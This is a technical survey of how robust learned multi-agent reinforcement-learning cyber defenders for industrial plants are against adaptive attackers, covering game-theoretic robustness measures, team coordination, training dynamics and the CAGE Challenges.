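# How robust are learned multi-agent cyber defenders to attackers who adapt? The case of cyber-physical systems

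## Learned defenders, adaptive attackers and physical processes

In a cyber-physical system, such as a factory, a power grid or a vehicle, computers and networks sense and control a physical process. An intruder can stop production, wreck equipment or injure people. In *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems*, Mern, Hatch and colleagues (2021) observed that human security teams cannot respond to every alert on an industrial network, and trained a software agent to take over part of the work. Other groups have since trained teams of agents for the same job.

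Learned defenders train in simulation, usually against attackers who follow a script. A real attacker can study the defence and change tactics, and a defender is robust to the extent that it still works when that happens. Much of the evidence on robustness comes from simulated office networks with no physical process, so it doesn't cover the physical consequences that mistakes in a plant, including the defender's own, can have.

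### A small plant and its defender

Operational technology (OT) is computing that monitors or controls physical equipment. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, describe a small plant with two water tanks. Each tank has its own programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly runs one control program. Staff supervise the tanks from two operator screens and program the controllers from an engineering workstation. The attacker starts on an office network that connects to these machines.

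The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes control as a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, a controller uses the measurement and a target to calculate what to do, and an actuator such as a valve or a motor acts on the process. When the water in a tank runs low, the PLC opens the inlet valve, and the next reading shows whether that was enough. An attacker who gains control of the PLC can open the valve and leave it open.

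Le and Stadler's defender can keep watching, reset one of the three supervisory machines, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the component and gives it a new address and credentials. This shuts the intruder out but may temporarily interrupt production. Defenders in other simulations can also raise alerts, isolate machines or patch them.

Most simulations penalize such actions. The penalty is necessary because, as *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) points out, a defender rewarded only for keeping the attacker out does best by cutting off everybody at once. Designers set the penalties by judgement, and the scales differ between simulations.

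Raising an alert mainly takes staff time. In the simulation of Mern and colleagues, which has 50 PLCs, sending a human analyst to look at a machine takes eight hours, carries a penalty of 0.05 and finds the intruder at most half the time. Isolation is more disruptive, since operators may lose sight of the equipment it cuts off. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) sets the penalty for shutting off a machine at its full availability value and the penalty for restricting its connections at half of that, because people can still work within their own part of the network. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025), every block on traffic carries a flat penalty of 1.0, twice the penalty for an unnecessary clean-up.

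Patching a real plant is slow, though a simulation can make it look easy. *Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Alqithami, 2025) gives the defenders of a simulated factory a positive reward for a successful patch. In a real plant, according to NIST, both the vendor and the operator must test a software update thoroughly, and the owner has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead.

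Le and Stadler give the defender a penalty of 2 for restoring a machine and 3 for restoring a tank process, so resetting the whole system carries a penalty of 12. Each tank process the attacker controls adds a penalty of 10 at every step. Resetting everything is therefore only slightly worse than leaving one tank corrupted for a single step. This may understate the harm of a reset in a real plant, since NIST warns that even a reboot is usually unacceptable where production has to run continuously. Some designers increase the penalty for restoring a host with the host's importance, as in *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

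The remaining option is to change how the plant runs. NIST describes moving gracefully from full automation to emergency operation, with operators more involved, and then to manual control. This takes more labour, is slower, and needs people on site, which many remote installations lack. Neither Le and Stadler's defender nor that of Mern and colleagues can take this action, though it would be an obvious option for a real operator.

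### Reinforcement learning and the Markov game

In reinforcement learning, the defender learns by practising in a simulation. The state is the full condition of the plant and its network at one moment, including how far the intruder has got. The defender never sees all of it. It receives a partial observation and picks an action, and the simulation returns the next observation and a numerical reward. In Le and Stadler's plant, the observation is only counts of data packets on various links. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a guide that grew out of a workshop with 25 specialists, gives typical rewards of minus 2 when a machine is compromised, minus 1 for restoring one and plus 0.1 for taking no action.

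The policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts it towards whatever brought the larger total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. Mern and colleagues used one-hour steps and a discount factor of 0.9995 per step, so an effect a month away keeps about 70 percent of its weight. This suits defending against intruders who prepare for months. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* that training takes thousands to millions of rounds. Nobody can reset a working network that often, so researchers rely on simulation.

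Size, local information and speed are all reasons to divide a defence among several agents. Oesch and colleagues note that current training methods do better when an agent has few actions to choose from, and that small specialised agents are easier to test and replace. Alqithami's factory has eight cells, each with a PLC and a local defender. If every defender chooses among four actions (do nothing, alert, quarantine, patch), a single central agent would have to choose among 65,536 combinations at each step, while a local agent chooses among four. Each part of a network also has its own local information. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, one agent sits in each part and learns what to tell the others. Some plants also have to compute close to the sensors and actuators to keep delays short, and an agent next to the controller need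 not wait for a distant centre. Several agents have to be coordinated, so Alqithami adds a ninth defending agent that combines the local reports and acts on the whole plant.

With an attacker in the picture, the standard model is the Markov game. Several players act at each step, the next state depends on the current state and on everybody's actions, and each player collects its own reward. In the partially observed form, each player also receives only its own, possibly noisy, observation. For a team of n defenders with actions a₁ to aₙ and an attacker with action b:

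s′ ~ P( · | s, a₁, …, aₙ, b),  oᵢ ~ Oᵢ( · | s, a₁, …, aₙ, b)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, oᵢ is what player i observes, and ~ means that the value is drawn at random from the probabilities on the right. *CSLE* (2026), a training platform for security agents, uses the first half of this line with a single defender. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024) note that if all players receive the same reward, the model becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A Dec-POMDP fits a team of defenders with identical goals, but it does not model an opponent as a separate player.

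That omission is common and is the root cause of the robustness problem. If the attacker's rule never changes, b is a function of what has happened so far, and a programmer can fold it into P. The game then becomes a one-sided problem in which the attacker is part of the environment. Le and Stadler build their model this way, and Hicks and colleagues describe it as the usual arrangement. Training produces a defender that is good against that P. When a real attacker changes tactics, P changes too, and the defender has not been trained for the new one.

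### A ladder of attackers

Studies differ widely in how much freedom they give the attacker, so a claim that a defender is robust means little until one knows which attacker it faced. In rising order of difficulty:

- One script. The attacker follows a single rule, often a flow chart with some chance in it, in training and in the test alike. The CAGE Challenges, a series of public simulated contests for learned cyber defenders, made this kind of test familiar.
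- A mixture of scripts. In Le and Stadler's formal model the attacker's strategy comes from a set of fixed ones. One heads straight for the tanks and another explores first. They call a third "adaptive", because it avoids recently reset machines and looks for another path. It reacts, but by a rule that its designers wrote in advance, so it is still a script.
- An unseen script. Mern and colleagues trained their agent against an attacker who captures three machines before moving deeper and finds 15 controllers before destroying any. They also tested it against a hastier one, who needs one machine and five controllers. The two attackers share a repertoire and differ in patience.
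- An attacker trained against a frozen defender. The researcher stops the defender's training and lets an attacker practise against it, with the defender's losses as the reward. This approximates the attacker's best response, and with it the defender's exploitability, meaning how much more such an attacker gains than it would against the best possible defence.
- An attacker who keeps learning while the defender does too. Alqithami trains the local defenders, the coordinator and the attacker together, and the attacker earns reward for every part of the factory it compromises.

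Palmer and colleagues list exploitability as one of three open problems for learned cyber defence, along with very large state spaces and action sets. Specialists at Hicks and colleagues' workshop wanted the field to move beyond fixed attackers to attackers that switch strategy or adapt and, where feasible, to training in which both sides evolve.

An attacker's success against a frozen defender is a definite finding, but its failure is only weak evidence of safety, because the attacker may have trained badly. Joint training does not test the defender it builds, because that defender has trained only against the attackers produced in the same run. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the frozen defender, may still find a weakness.

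### Three routes of attack

The ladder describes how cleverly an attacker chooses actions, but not which parts of the system the attacker can affect. Most simulations allow only the simplest kind of attack, in which the intruder acts in the network or the plant. The intruder moves from machine to machine until one gives access to a controller, then tampers with the process. The defenders studied by Mern and colleagues and by Le and Stadler face only this kind of attack. Their observations may be noisy or incomplete, but the attacker does not forge them.

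An attacker can also forge the data a defender relies on. NIST's list of incidents a plant may face includes false information sent to operators, either to hide a change or to provoke a wrong reaction, and a software defender can be deceived in the same way. Hicks and colleagues mention an early training environment, FARLAND, in which the attacker manipulates what the defender observes. In *BALLAST*, a defence for water treatment, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) consider both false sensor readings and an attacker who corrupts up to 10 percent of the plant records from which the defence periodically retrains. As a check, they compare the change in a tank's volume with the flow in and out. They acknowledge that an attacker who falsifies sensor readings and command logs together, so that the figures still agree, would get past this check.

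An attacker can also target the members of the defending team. In a Byzantine failure, a component keeps participating but behaves arbitrarily or maliciously, and Alqithami cites earlier work that models such failures in teams of learning agents. If each PLC in the two-tank plant had its own defending agent, a compromised agent could falsely report that all is well, or reset the healthy tank. The other agents would have learned to cooperate with an uncompromised partner, so their training would give them no particular reason to distrust it.

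### What the physical process changes

Damage to physical equipment can be permanent. A technician can wipe and reinstall an infected laptop, but no software action repairs a wrecked pump. Simulations tend to understate this difference. Mern and colleagues' reward function subtracts 0.05 from the hourly score for each disrupted PLC and 0.1 for each destroyed one. The defender can reverse the destruction by ordering a replacement for a penalty of 0.04, only a tenth of which counts. The reward doesn't include injuries or spills. A defender trained on such a reward has no reason to treat irreversible damage as different in kind from disruption.

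Control loops have strict time limits, with cycle times that NIST puts at anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. At the water plant that BALLAST takes as its model, the controller scans its inputs every 500 milliseconds, and a command that arrives late waits for the next scan. To leave a wide margin, BALLAST allows 50 milliseconds to deliver control traffic and another 50 to decide on a network change and install it. Le and Stadler's defender acts every 30 seconds, and that of Mern and colleagues acts once an hour. Defenders this slow can evict an intruder who is still preparing, but they can't stop a bad command within the control cycle. Le and Stadler also acknowledge that actions in their model take effect at once. Real actions take time, and an attacker who knows the delay could exploit it.

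The process also has limits that it must never cross. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues specify 500 to 800 millimetres of water in one tank, 800 to 1,000 in another, and a pH between 6.75 and 7.25. They reject training methods that respect such limits only on average, because one excursion can damage equipment. Instead, they use a filter that forecasts the effect of each proposed action and blocks any that would bring the plant too close to a limit. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) proposes a similar filter, which replaces an unsafe action with a harmless one such as holding the current posture. A penalty in the reward discourages unsafe actions during training but does not by itself prevent them afterwards. However, the filter depends on forecasts and sensor readings that an attacker may be able to distort. An attacker who could hold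 a tank near its limit might also keep the defence from acting at all.

Finally, the defence itself can cause harm. BALLAST changes network addresses so that an intruder's map of the network goes out of date, and every change risks losing a few packets. The control loop absorbs the loss if the valves are at rest, but a moving valve may stay in the wrong position for a full scan. Heavier responses can mean disconnecting equipment or shutting the process down, which may be what the attacker wanted, and triggering a false alarm is an easier way to cause this than breaking in. According to NIST, any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet modelled operational safety. Their model assigns a penalty of 3 to resetting a tank's process, whether the tank is half full or about to overflow.

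## What theory says about robustness to a best-responding attacker

Game theory precisely defines robustness against an attacker who has studied the defence. In a small example, a defender has one guard for two cells, A and B. Each day the defender guards one cell and the attacker hits one. A hit on the guarded cell does no harm, but an unguarded hit does 3 units of damage at A and 1 at B. In the past, 90 percent of attacks went to A.

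A defender trained on that record learns to guard A every day. It loses only when the attack hits B, so its average loss on the record is 0.1. An attacker who knows the policy hits B every time, and the average loss rises to 1.

Suppose the defender instead guards A with probability p and B otherwise, choosing independently each day. The average loss is then 3(1 − p) from an attack on A and p from an attack on B, and the attacker picks the target with the larger loss. The defender does best by making the two equal, which gives p = 3/4 and an average loss of 0.75 at either target. No policy can guarantee a smaller loss, because a higher p raises the loss at B above 0.75 and a lower p does the same at A. This guaranteed loss is the value of the game. A defender who always guards A loses 1 to a best response, so that policy's exploitability is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

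Against the recorded attacks, however, the robust policy's loss is seven and a half times that of "always A" (0.75 compared with 0.1). It spends one day in four guarding B, which attackers rarely hit, and leaves A, the expensive cell, open to the common attack. Ranking the policies by past attacks therefore favors "always A", which is the right choice if future attackers behave like past ones. But the ranking assumes that they will, so it can't be evidence that they will.

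Collecting attacks from a stronger opponent doesn't solve the problem. An attacker who plays this game optimally hits A a quarter of the time. The defender then loses 3 × ¼ × (1 − p) + ¾ × p, which is 0.75 for every p. "Always A", "always B" and the robust policy would all score the same on a test set drawn from the optimal attacker. The attacker has to adapt to the particular defender to expose a weakness.

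Randomizing also helps only if each day's draw stays secret. The best-responding attacker knows that p is 3/4 but not where the guard is today. If the attacker can see the guard, the robust policy loses 1 on three days in four and 3 on the other. That averages 1.5, which is worse than always guarding A.

### Measures of robustness

Let L(π, β) be the expected loss when the defender follows policy π and the attacker follows strategy β. This is the total discounted reward, or return, with its sign changed. The usual measures are:

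- Average loss on a fixed attack set. For attackers β₁ to βₖ with weights w₁ to wₖ, this is Σⱼ wⱼ L(π, βⱼ).
- Worst case over the set: maxⱼ L(π, βⱼ).
- Best-response value: L\*(π) = max L(π, β) over every strategy β open to the attacker.
- Exploitability: L\*(π) − v, where v = min over π of L\*(π) is the value of the game.
- Regret against a given attacker: L(π, β) − min L(π′, β) over all policies π′. This is what the defender could have saved by playing the best policy for that attacker.
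- Tail risk, usually as conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level α it is the average loss in the worst fraction α of runs. If X is the loss in one run, CVaR = min over c of { c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / α }.

The average over a set of scripted attackers never exceeds the worst case over that set, which never exceeds the best-response value. Adding scripts to a test can narrow the gap to the best-response value, but the test doesn't measure how much of the gap remains.

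| Measure in the two-cell game | Always guard A | Guard A three times in four |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the record | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Regret on the record | 0 | 0.65 |
| Best-response value | 1 | 0.75 |
| Exploitability | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average loss on the worst 10% of days, on the record | 1 | 3 |

The policy with zero exploitability has worse tail risk than always guarding A. On 22.5 percent of days it guards B while the attacker targets A, so the worst tenth of its days all bring a loss of 3. A defender who always guards A never loses more than 1 a day, whoever attacks. Exploitability averages over the defender's own random draws, so it treats a one-in-four chance of losing 3 as equal to a certain loss of 0.75. If a loss of 3 stands for a wrecked pump, an operator could reasonably prefer always guarding A. Exploitability alone is therefore not enough to evaluate defenders for a plant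 where some damage is permanent.

Authors also use the word exploitability for different quantities. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use the average amount by which the players fall short of the game's value. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, note that in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the word often refers to the sum of these shortfalls, also called NashConv. When the defender who always guards A is paired with the attacker from the record, the defender falls short by 0.25. The attacker falls short by 0.65, because a defender who knows the 90 percent habit can hold the loss to 0.1. The pair's exploitability could therefore be reported as 0.25 (the defender's shortfall alone), 0.45 (the average) or 0.9 (the sum). The sum can be calculated without knowing the game's value,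 which cancels out, and nobody knows that value in a large game.

### Physical measures

A loss in reward units means little to a plant operator. Measures in physical units are easier to interpret:

- Share of time compromised is the fraction of time steps in which the attacker controls at least one controller, or at least one from a list of critical ones.
- Recovery time runs from the start of a disturbance until the process is back in its normal range and has stayed there for a stated period. Without the second condition, a tank whose level swings up and down counts as recovered every time it passes through the range. Runs that never recover need a separate count. If the analyst drops them, a defender that sometimes loses the plant altogether can look fast.
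- Unserved load is the demand that the plant failed to meet: Σₜ max(0, Dₜ − Sₜ) Δt, where Dₜ is demand, Sₜ is supply and Δt is the length of a step. On a power grid the unit is the megawatt-hour, and at a waterworks it is the cubic metre.
- Safety-limit violations can mean the number of excursions, their duration, their depth, or the probability that a run contains any at all. For a limit that the process must never cross, the probability matters most.

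These measures can conflict. A defender that constantly resets controllers may keep the share of time they are compromised very low but leave a great deal of load unserved.

Any of them can replace L in the formulas for best-response value and exploitability, but the attacker must then train on the same measure. An attacker rewarded for capturing machines has no reason to push a tank past its limit, so finding that it causes few violations is weak evidence that the plant is safe.

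### Why a trained attacker gives only a lower bound

Suppose that a researcher trains an attacker against a frozen defender. Call the result β̂. Since β̂ is only one of the strategies open to the attacker,

L(π, β̂) ≤ max L(π, β) = L\*(π).

Apart from sampling error, the measured loss can therefore be too low but not too high, so subtracting v from it gives a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose an attacker is trained against "always A", but training stops too early and the attacker hits each cell half the time. The measured loss is 0.5, and the estimated exploitability is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. True exploitability is never negative, so the poor training is obvious. In a realistic simulation, it would not be obvious because v is unknown.

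Exact best responses are intractable for realistic networks, so Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) approximate them with deep reinforcement learning in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*. They model an attacker and a defender on an enterprise network, with no physical process, as a zero-sum game in which each side sees only part of the state. To handle networks of up to 20,000 devices, they limit each side to a short list of promising devices at each step. They prove that if this limit loses at most ε in any one decision, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With the discount factor of 0.9995 that Mern and colleagues used for slow industrial intrusions, the bound is 2,000ε, so small omissions could add up to a large missed attack. The bound also does not cover errors in the learning itself.

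We can measure how loose the lower bound is in games small or simple enough for an exact answer. Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter that combined a neural network with look-ahead search, using the opponent's policy during the search. They tested it on two-player Texas Hold'em poker with a reduced set of bets. Against a player who always calls, the exploiter won 1.61 big blinds per game out of a possible 2.33, or 69 percent, while an older method with a hand-written poker rule won 2.31. Against a player who acts at random, the trained exploiter did better, winning 8.71 out of a possible 8.80 compared with 5.69 for the older method. Neither method is reliably better, so it makes sense to run several attackers and keep the largest loss.

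Their chess result is more worrying. The exploiter learned to beat a chess program saved after 50,000 training batches, but it failed against versions saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues suggest that it had nothing to learn from because it never won a game at the start. A cyber defender that blocks every unskilled early attack could produce the same result, and its designers could mistake the attacker's lack of a learning signal for security.

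In Go, the exploiter beat a program that had won every game against two established Go programs. The exploiter steered play towards final positions that the program misjudged as certain wins. More search per move made the exploit slower to find but didn't prevent it. The exploit depended on how computer Go environments score a finished board, since human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the game to the program. Attackers trained in a cyber simulation can likewise exploit a quirk of the simulator. The lower bound then holds for the simulated defence but may not hold for the real one.

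Ordinary matches would not have revealed such weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues played a nearly optimal strategy against a weak learned agent at Leduc poker, a very small variant of poker. The strategy won, but only about 30 percent as much as a best response would have. Like the optimal attacker in the two-cell game, it was designed to be safe rather than to exploit its opponent's mistakes.

A falling estimate is also ambiguous. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker and trains best-response agents against successive versions of it. The best-response agents' average reward fell from about 1.0 per round against an early version to about 0.25 against later ones. These figures are lower bounds, as the paper notes, because a better exploiter might earn more. The Liar's Poker agent probably improved, but part of the fall could be because its weaknesses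 became harder for that training method to find.

If defender X loses 1.0 to its trained attacker and defender Y loses 0.8 to its own, Y could still be the worse of the two, because these losses are only lower bounds on each defender's true worst case. The comparison is stronger evidence if both attackers had the same training budget, several random starts and a choice of methods. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for a pair of strategies that nobody has refuted as an equilibrium with the resources available.

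### Teams that cannot coordinate

A team of defenders can guarantee less if its members can't coordinate their choices. Suppose two cells, A and B, matter equally, and two defenders stop an attack only if both are at the attacked cell. If they share a secret coin toss, both go to A on heads and to B on tails. The attacker can't predict the toss, so they stop half of all attacks.

Without the coin, one defender goes to A with probability x and the other, independently, with probability y. They stop an attack on A with probability xy and an attack on B with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). The product of these probabilities is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. The smaller of the two is therefore at most 1/4, and the attacker will choose the cell with the smaller probability. The defenders do best by each tossing their own fair coin, which stops a quarter of attacks.

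Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, presents this game as a three-player version of matching pennies and explains how the guarantee depends on what teammates can share. Teammates who can talk privately throughout are in effect one player. If they can only agree on plans beforehand, they can still draw one joint plan at random and each play their part in it. They don't have to meet to do this, since a common signal such as a clock can seed everyone's random number generator. Teammates who share nothing are limited to independent strategies, and the set that does best against a best-responding opponent is called the team-maxmin strategy.

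von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced this solution. They proved, as Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, summarize it, that every team-maxmin strategy belongs to a Nash equilibrium and that no other Nash equilibrium gives the team more. In a Nash equilibrium no single player can gain by changing strategy alone.

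In cyber defence, the agents need a secret key as well as a clock, because the attacker can read the clock too. If the attacker learns the key and predicts the shared coin, it can send every attack to the cell where neither defender is, and they stop nothing. With independent coins, they would still have stopped a quarter of the attacks. Shared randomness therefore raises the guarantee but depends on a secret that every team member holds, including any member the attacker has compromised.

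The two-defender game also complicates the definition of exploitability. With a single defender, the value of the game is the same whether the defender or the attacker commits to a strategy first. This is the minmax theorem, and Farina shows that it fails for uncoordinated teams. If the team commits first, it can guarantee stopping a quarter of attacks. If the attacker commits first to choosing a target by a fair coin flip, both defenders can go to A and stop half. A pair that always goes to A stops nothing against a best response, so its exploitability is 1/4 measured against what uncoordinated defenders can guarantee and 1/2 measured against what coordinated defenders can. An exploitability figure for a team is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the benchmark.

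In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) worked out how large the gap between the coordinated and uncoordinated results can get. They call the ratio between the two the price of uncorrelation. With n players, counting the attacker, and m actions per player, the maximum ratio is m to the power n − 2. This is 2 in the two-defender game and 4⁷, or 16,384, for eight defenders with four options each, as in Alqithami's simulated factory. A game reaches the maximum if the team scores only when everybody picks the same option as the attacker, which is an extreme condition. In games with random payoffs, Basilico and colleagues found an average ratio close to 1, and about 1.15 for two teammates with many actions.

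Real defences probably lie between random payoffs and exact matching. Coordination adds little if one agent can isolate the compromised machine alone, but it may matter a lot if an intruder has two routes to a controller and two agents must close them at the same moment. Its value also depends on how much harm the opponent can do. Orzech and Rinard study a team that sends traffic across a network while an opponent adds costs to some links. With ten separate routes and three agents, their formula gives a price of about 2.7. If the opponent could block a link completely, the worst-case price on the same network would be 100. Attacks also unfold over many steps, which does not improve the worst case. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) reports that the loss from weaker forms of coordination can grow without limit as a sequential game gets larger.

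Uncoordinated teams can also settle on a poor equilibrium. Suppose both defenders guard A and the attacker always hits B. The defenders stop nothing, but neither can do better by moving alone, because one defender at B is not enough. This is a Nash equilibrium worth 0, while the team-maxmin equilibrium is worth 0.25. Basilico and colleagues use a game of this kind to show that the worst equilibrium can be infinitely worse than the best. If each agent in a team only checks whether changing its own strategy would help, training can stop at such an equilibrium.

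### What learning can guarantee for a team

Adversarial team Markov games extend the team problem to many steps, with several agents who share a reward facing one adversary. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) gives a learning method that provably reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in these games. The players take turns updating, and each needs to observe only the state and its own reward. The number of samples grows polynomially with the number of states, the required precision, the time horizon and the sum of the players' action counts. Alqithami's eight local defenders add only 32 to that sum, although they have 65,536 joint actions.

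Applying the theorem to a plant is harder. Its policies depend on the full state, which no cyber defender sees. The number of states is also enormous. Fifty controllers that can each be healthy, disrupted or destroyed have about 7 × 10²³ joint states. Finally, the method finds a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one for the team. The guarantee does not rule out the outcome in which both defenders guard A and stop nothing.

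Finding the best equilibrium is much harder. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, note that team-maxmin equilibria are intractable even to approximate, but they give an efficient method for finding an approximate Nash equilibrium against several independent attackers, each with its own targets. In one of their examples, two defenders must be in the same cell to catch an intruder.

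The method depends on the attackers being independent. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) consider attackers who share a goal but can't coordinate perfectly. They prove that with only two players on each side, finding even a moderately precise equilibrium is as hard as in games with no zero-sum structure, for which no efficient general method is known. They think this explains earlier findings that natural learning methods fail to converge in these team games.

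The hardness results do not rule out defence against organized intruders. Attackers who coordinate perfectly count as one player, so the theory for a single adversary applies to them. The results also concern the worst games in a class, and a particular network may be much easier. But they do mean that no general theorem is available to certify a defence trained against a loosely coordinated group.

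### Circling and stalling

Even one defender and one attacker can fail to settle if both learn at once. In matching pennies, the defender scores +1 for choosing the attacked cell and −1 otherwise. Let the defender choose A with probability ½ + x and the attacker hit A with probability ½ + y. The defender's average score is then 4xy, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. If each side continuously adjusts its own probability in the direction that helps it most,

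dx/dt = 4y,  dy/dt = −4x.

The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(4y) + 2y(−4x) = 0, so the pair circles the equilibrium without getting any closer to it. The attacker drifts towards B, the defender follows, and the attacker drifts back to A.

Real training takes discrete steps, which makes matters worse. If both sides step at once with step size η, their squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + 16η² per step. With η = 0.05, that is 4 percent growth, and the pair spirals outwards until the probabilities reach their limits. Taking turns to update helps somewhat. According to *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019), players who alternate stay at roughly the same distance from the equilibrium, so they cycle rather than spiral outwards. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021)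 proves that continuous gradient play keeps returning close to its starting point even when the payoffs vary periodically.

These results are for simple games with smooth payoffs, but they suggest caution about joint training. A researcher who stops the run and keeps the latest defender has picked an arbitrary point on the circle. The defender's average score over a full circle is 0, the value of the game, so the contest can look even although every version of the defender is exploitable. The average of the strategies over the whole run is more useful. With alternating updates, each player's total regret stays bounded, so regret per round shrinks towards zero and the averaged strategies approach an equilibrium. This is one reason to keep a pool of past policies, as the double oracle algorithm does. Another remedy is to train strategies to reduce an estimate of their exploitability. *ApproxED*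 (2023) does this using learned best responses, and reports better results than earlier methods, which often cycled or diverged.

Training can also stall far from any equilibrium. A neural network usually produces a probability through a squashing function such as p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training adjusts θ. At θ = 10 the defender chooses A with probability 0.99995. If the attacker always hits B, the defender scores almost −1 per round, but the gradient with respect to θ is only about −0.00009 because the function is nearly flat there. The attacker is already playing a best response, so its gradient is also close to zero. The learning curves are therefore flat even though the defender loses almost every round. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies games with probabilities produced in this way and finds both cycles and spurious resting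 points.

Kalogiannis and colleagues avoid the problem by adjusting the probabilities directly and assuming that play can start in any state. Under those conditions, a player whose gradient is close to zero is also close to a best response. The guarantee applies to each player separately, so it doesn't help the two defenders stuck at A. Neural-network policies generally lack even this guarantee, so a flat learning curve is weak evidence of their robustness.

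### Attackers with goals of their own

Zero-sum models assume that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Many cyber simulations break this assumption, because restoring a machine lowers the defender's reward without raising the attacker's. Attackers may also have other goals, such as stealing data or collecting a ransom.

In the single-guard example, where the defender loses 3 at A and 1 at B, the attacker might instead be a thief who gains 1 from an unguarded hit on A and 3 from one on B. The thief prefers B whenever the probability p of guarding A is above 1/4. A defender who knows this can guard A slightly more than a quarter of the time. The thief then goes to B and usually finds the guard there, so the average loss is just over 0.25 instead of 0.75.

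This is a Stackelberg model, in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker observes it, then responds in its own interest. Commitment helps the defender here. If both sides chose at the same time, in equilibrium the defender would guard A a quarter of the time and the thief would hit A a quarter of the time, for an average loss of 0.75. In a zero-sum game, commitment brings no such gain. The Stackelberg model suits cyber defence fairly well, since a deployed policy stays in place while an intruder probes it.

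However, the gain depends on being right about what the attacker wants. If the supposed thief is a saboteur who wants to cause the greatest loss, the policy that guards A a quarter of the time loses 2.25. The zero-sum policy never loses more than 0.75 on average, whatever the attacker wants, because it allows for the most harmful choice. Its guarantee fails only if the attacker can do something the model left out.

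A Bayesian model represents uncertainty about the attacker's goals by assigning a probability to each type of attacker. Suppose the attacker is a saboteur with probability μ and a thief otherwise. For p between 1/4 and 3/4, the saboteur hits A and the thief hits B, so the expected loss is 3μ(1 − p) + (1 − μ)p. This loss falls as p rises if μ is above 1/4, and grows if μ is below 1/4. The defender should therefore keep the zero-sum policy unless it is more than 75 percent sure that it faces a thief. At μ = 0.1, guarding A just over a quarter of the time lowers the expected loss to about 0.45, but a saboteur would still inflict a loss of about 2.25.

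The probabilities in a Bayesian model usually come from past incidents or expert judgement, so they can be misleading in the same way as the record of attacks on A. An attacker who knows what the defender believes can also imitate the more common type at first and switch later. If a wrong guess about the attacker's type could destroy equipment, the zero-sum policy's higher average loss may be worth accepting.

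## Tests against scripted attackers

The best-known tests against scripted attackers are the CAGE Challenges, which began in 2021. They are organised by The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The first two challenges have one defender on a small enterprise network. The third uses a network of drones, and the fourth has a team of defenders on a larger enterprise network. Researchers have built most of the later tests on the second and fourth challenges, neither of which models a physical process.

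### One defender and two attackers

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, which ran in 2022. The challenge simulates a network that supports a factory, but not the factory itself. The network's 13 machines are divided into user machines, enterprise servers, and an operational part with the server that the attacker wants to disrupt. The attacker starts with full control (root access) of one user machine, which the defender can never win back. To get further, the attacker has to find other machines, scan their services, exploit a weakness and then gain root access.

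At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can monitor the network, analyse one machine, plant a decoy service, remove an intruder who does not yet have root access, or restore a machine to a clean state. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, 2025) found that decoys block up to 94 percent of the exploits that would have given the attacker root access directly.

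The reward at each step is

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10d

where h is the number of ordinary machines on which the attacker has root access and s is the number of such servers. The term r is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and d is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. A perfect score is 0. One step of disruption carries the same penalty as ten restores.

The defenders face three scripted attackers. B-line starts with enough information about the network to take the shortest path to the operational server. Meander starts without the network's layout and tries to take over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next. The third attacker does nothing, which tests whether the defender can leave a healthy network alone. Each defender plays 1,000 games against each attacker at each of three lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps).

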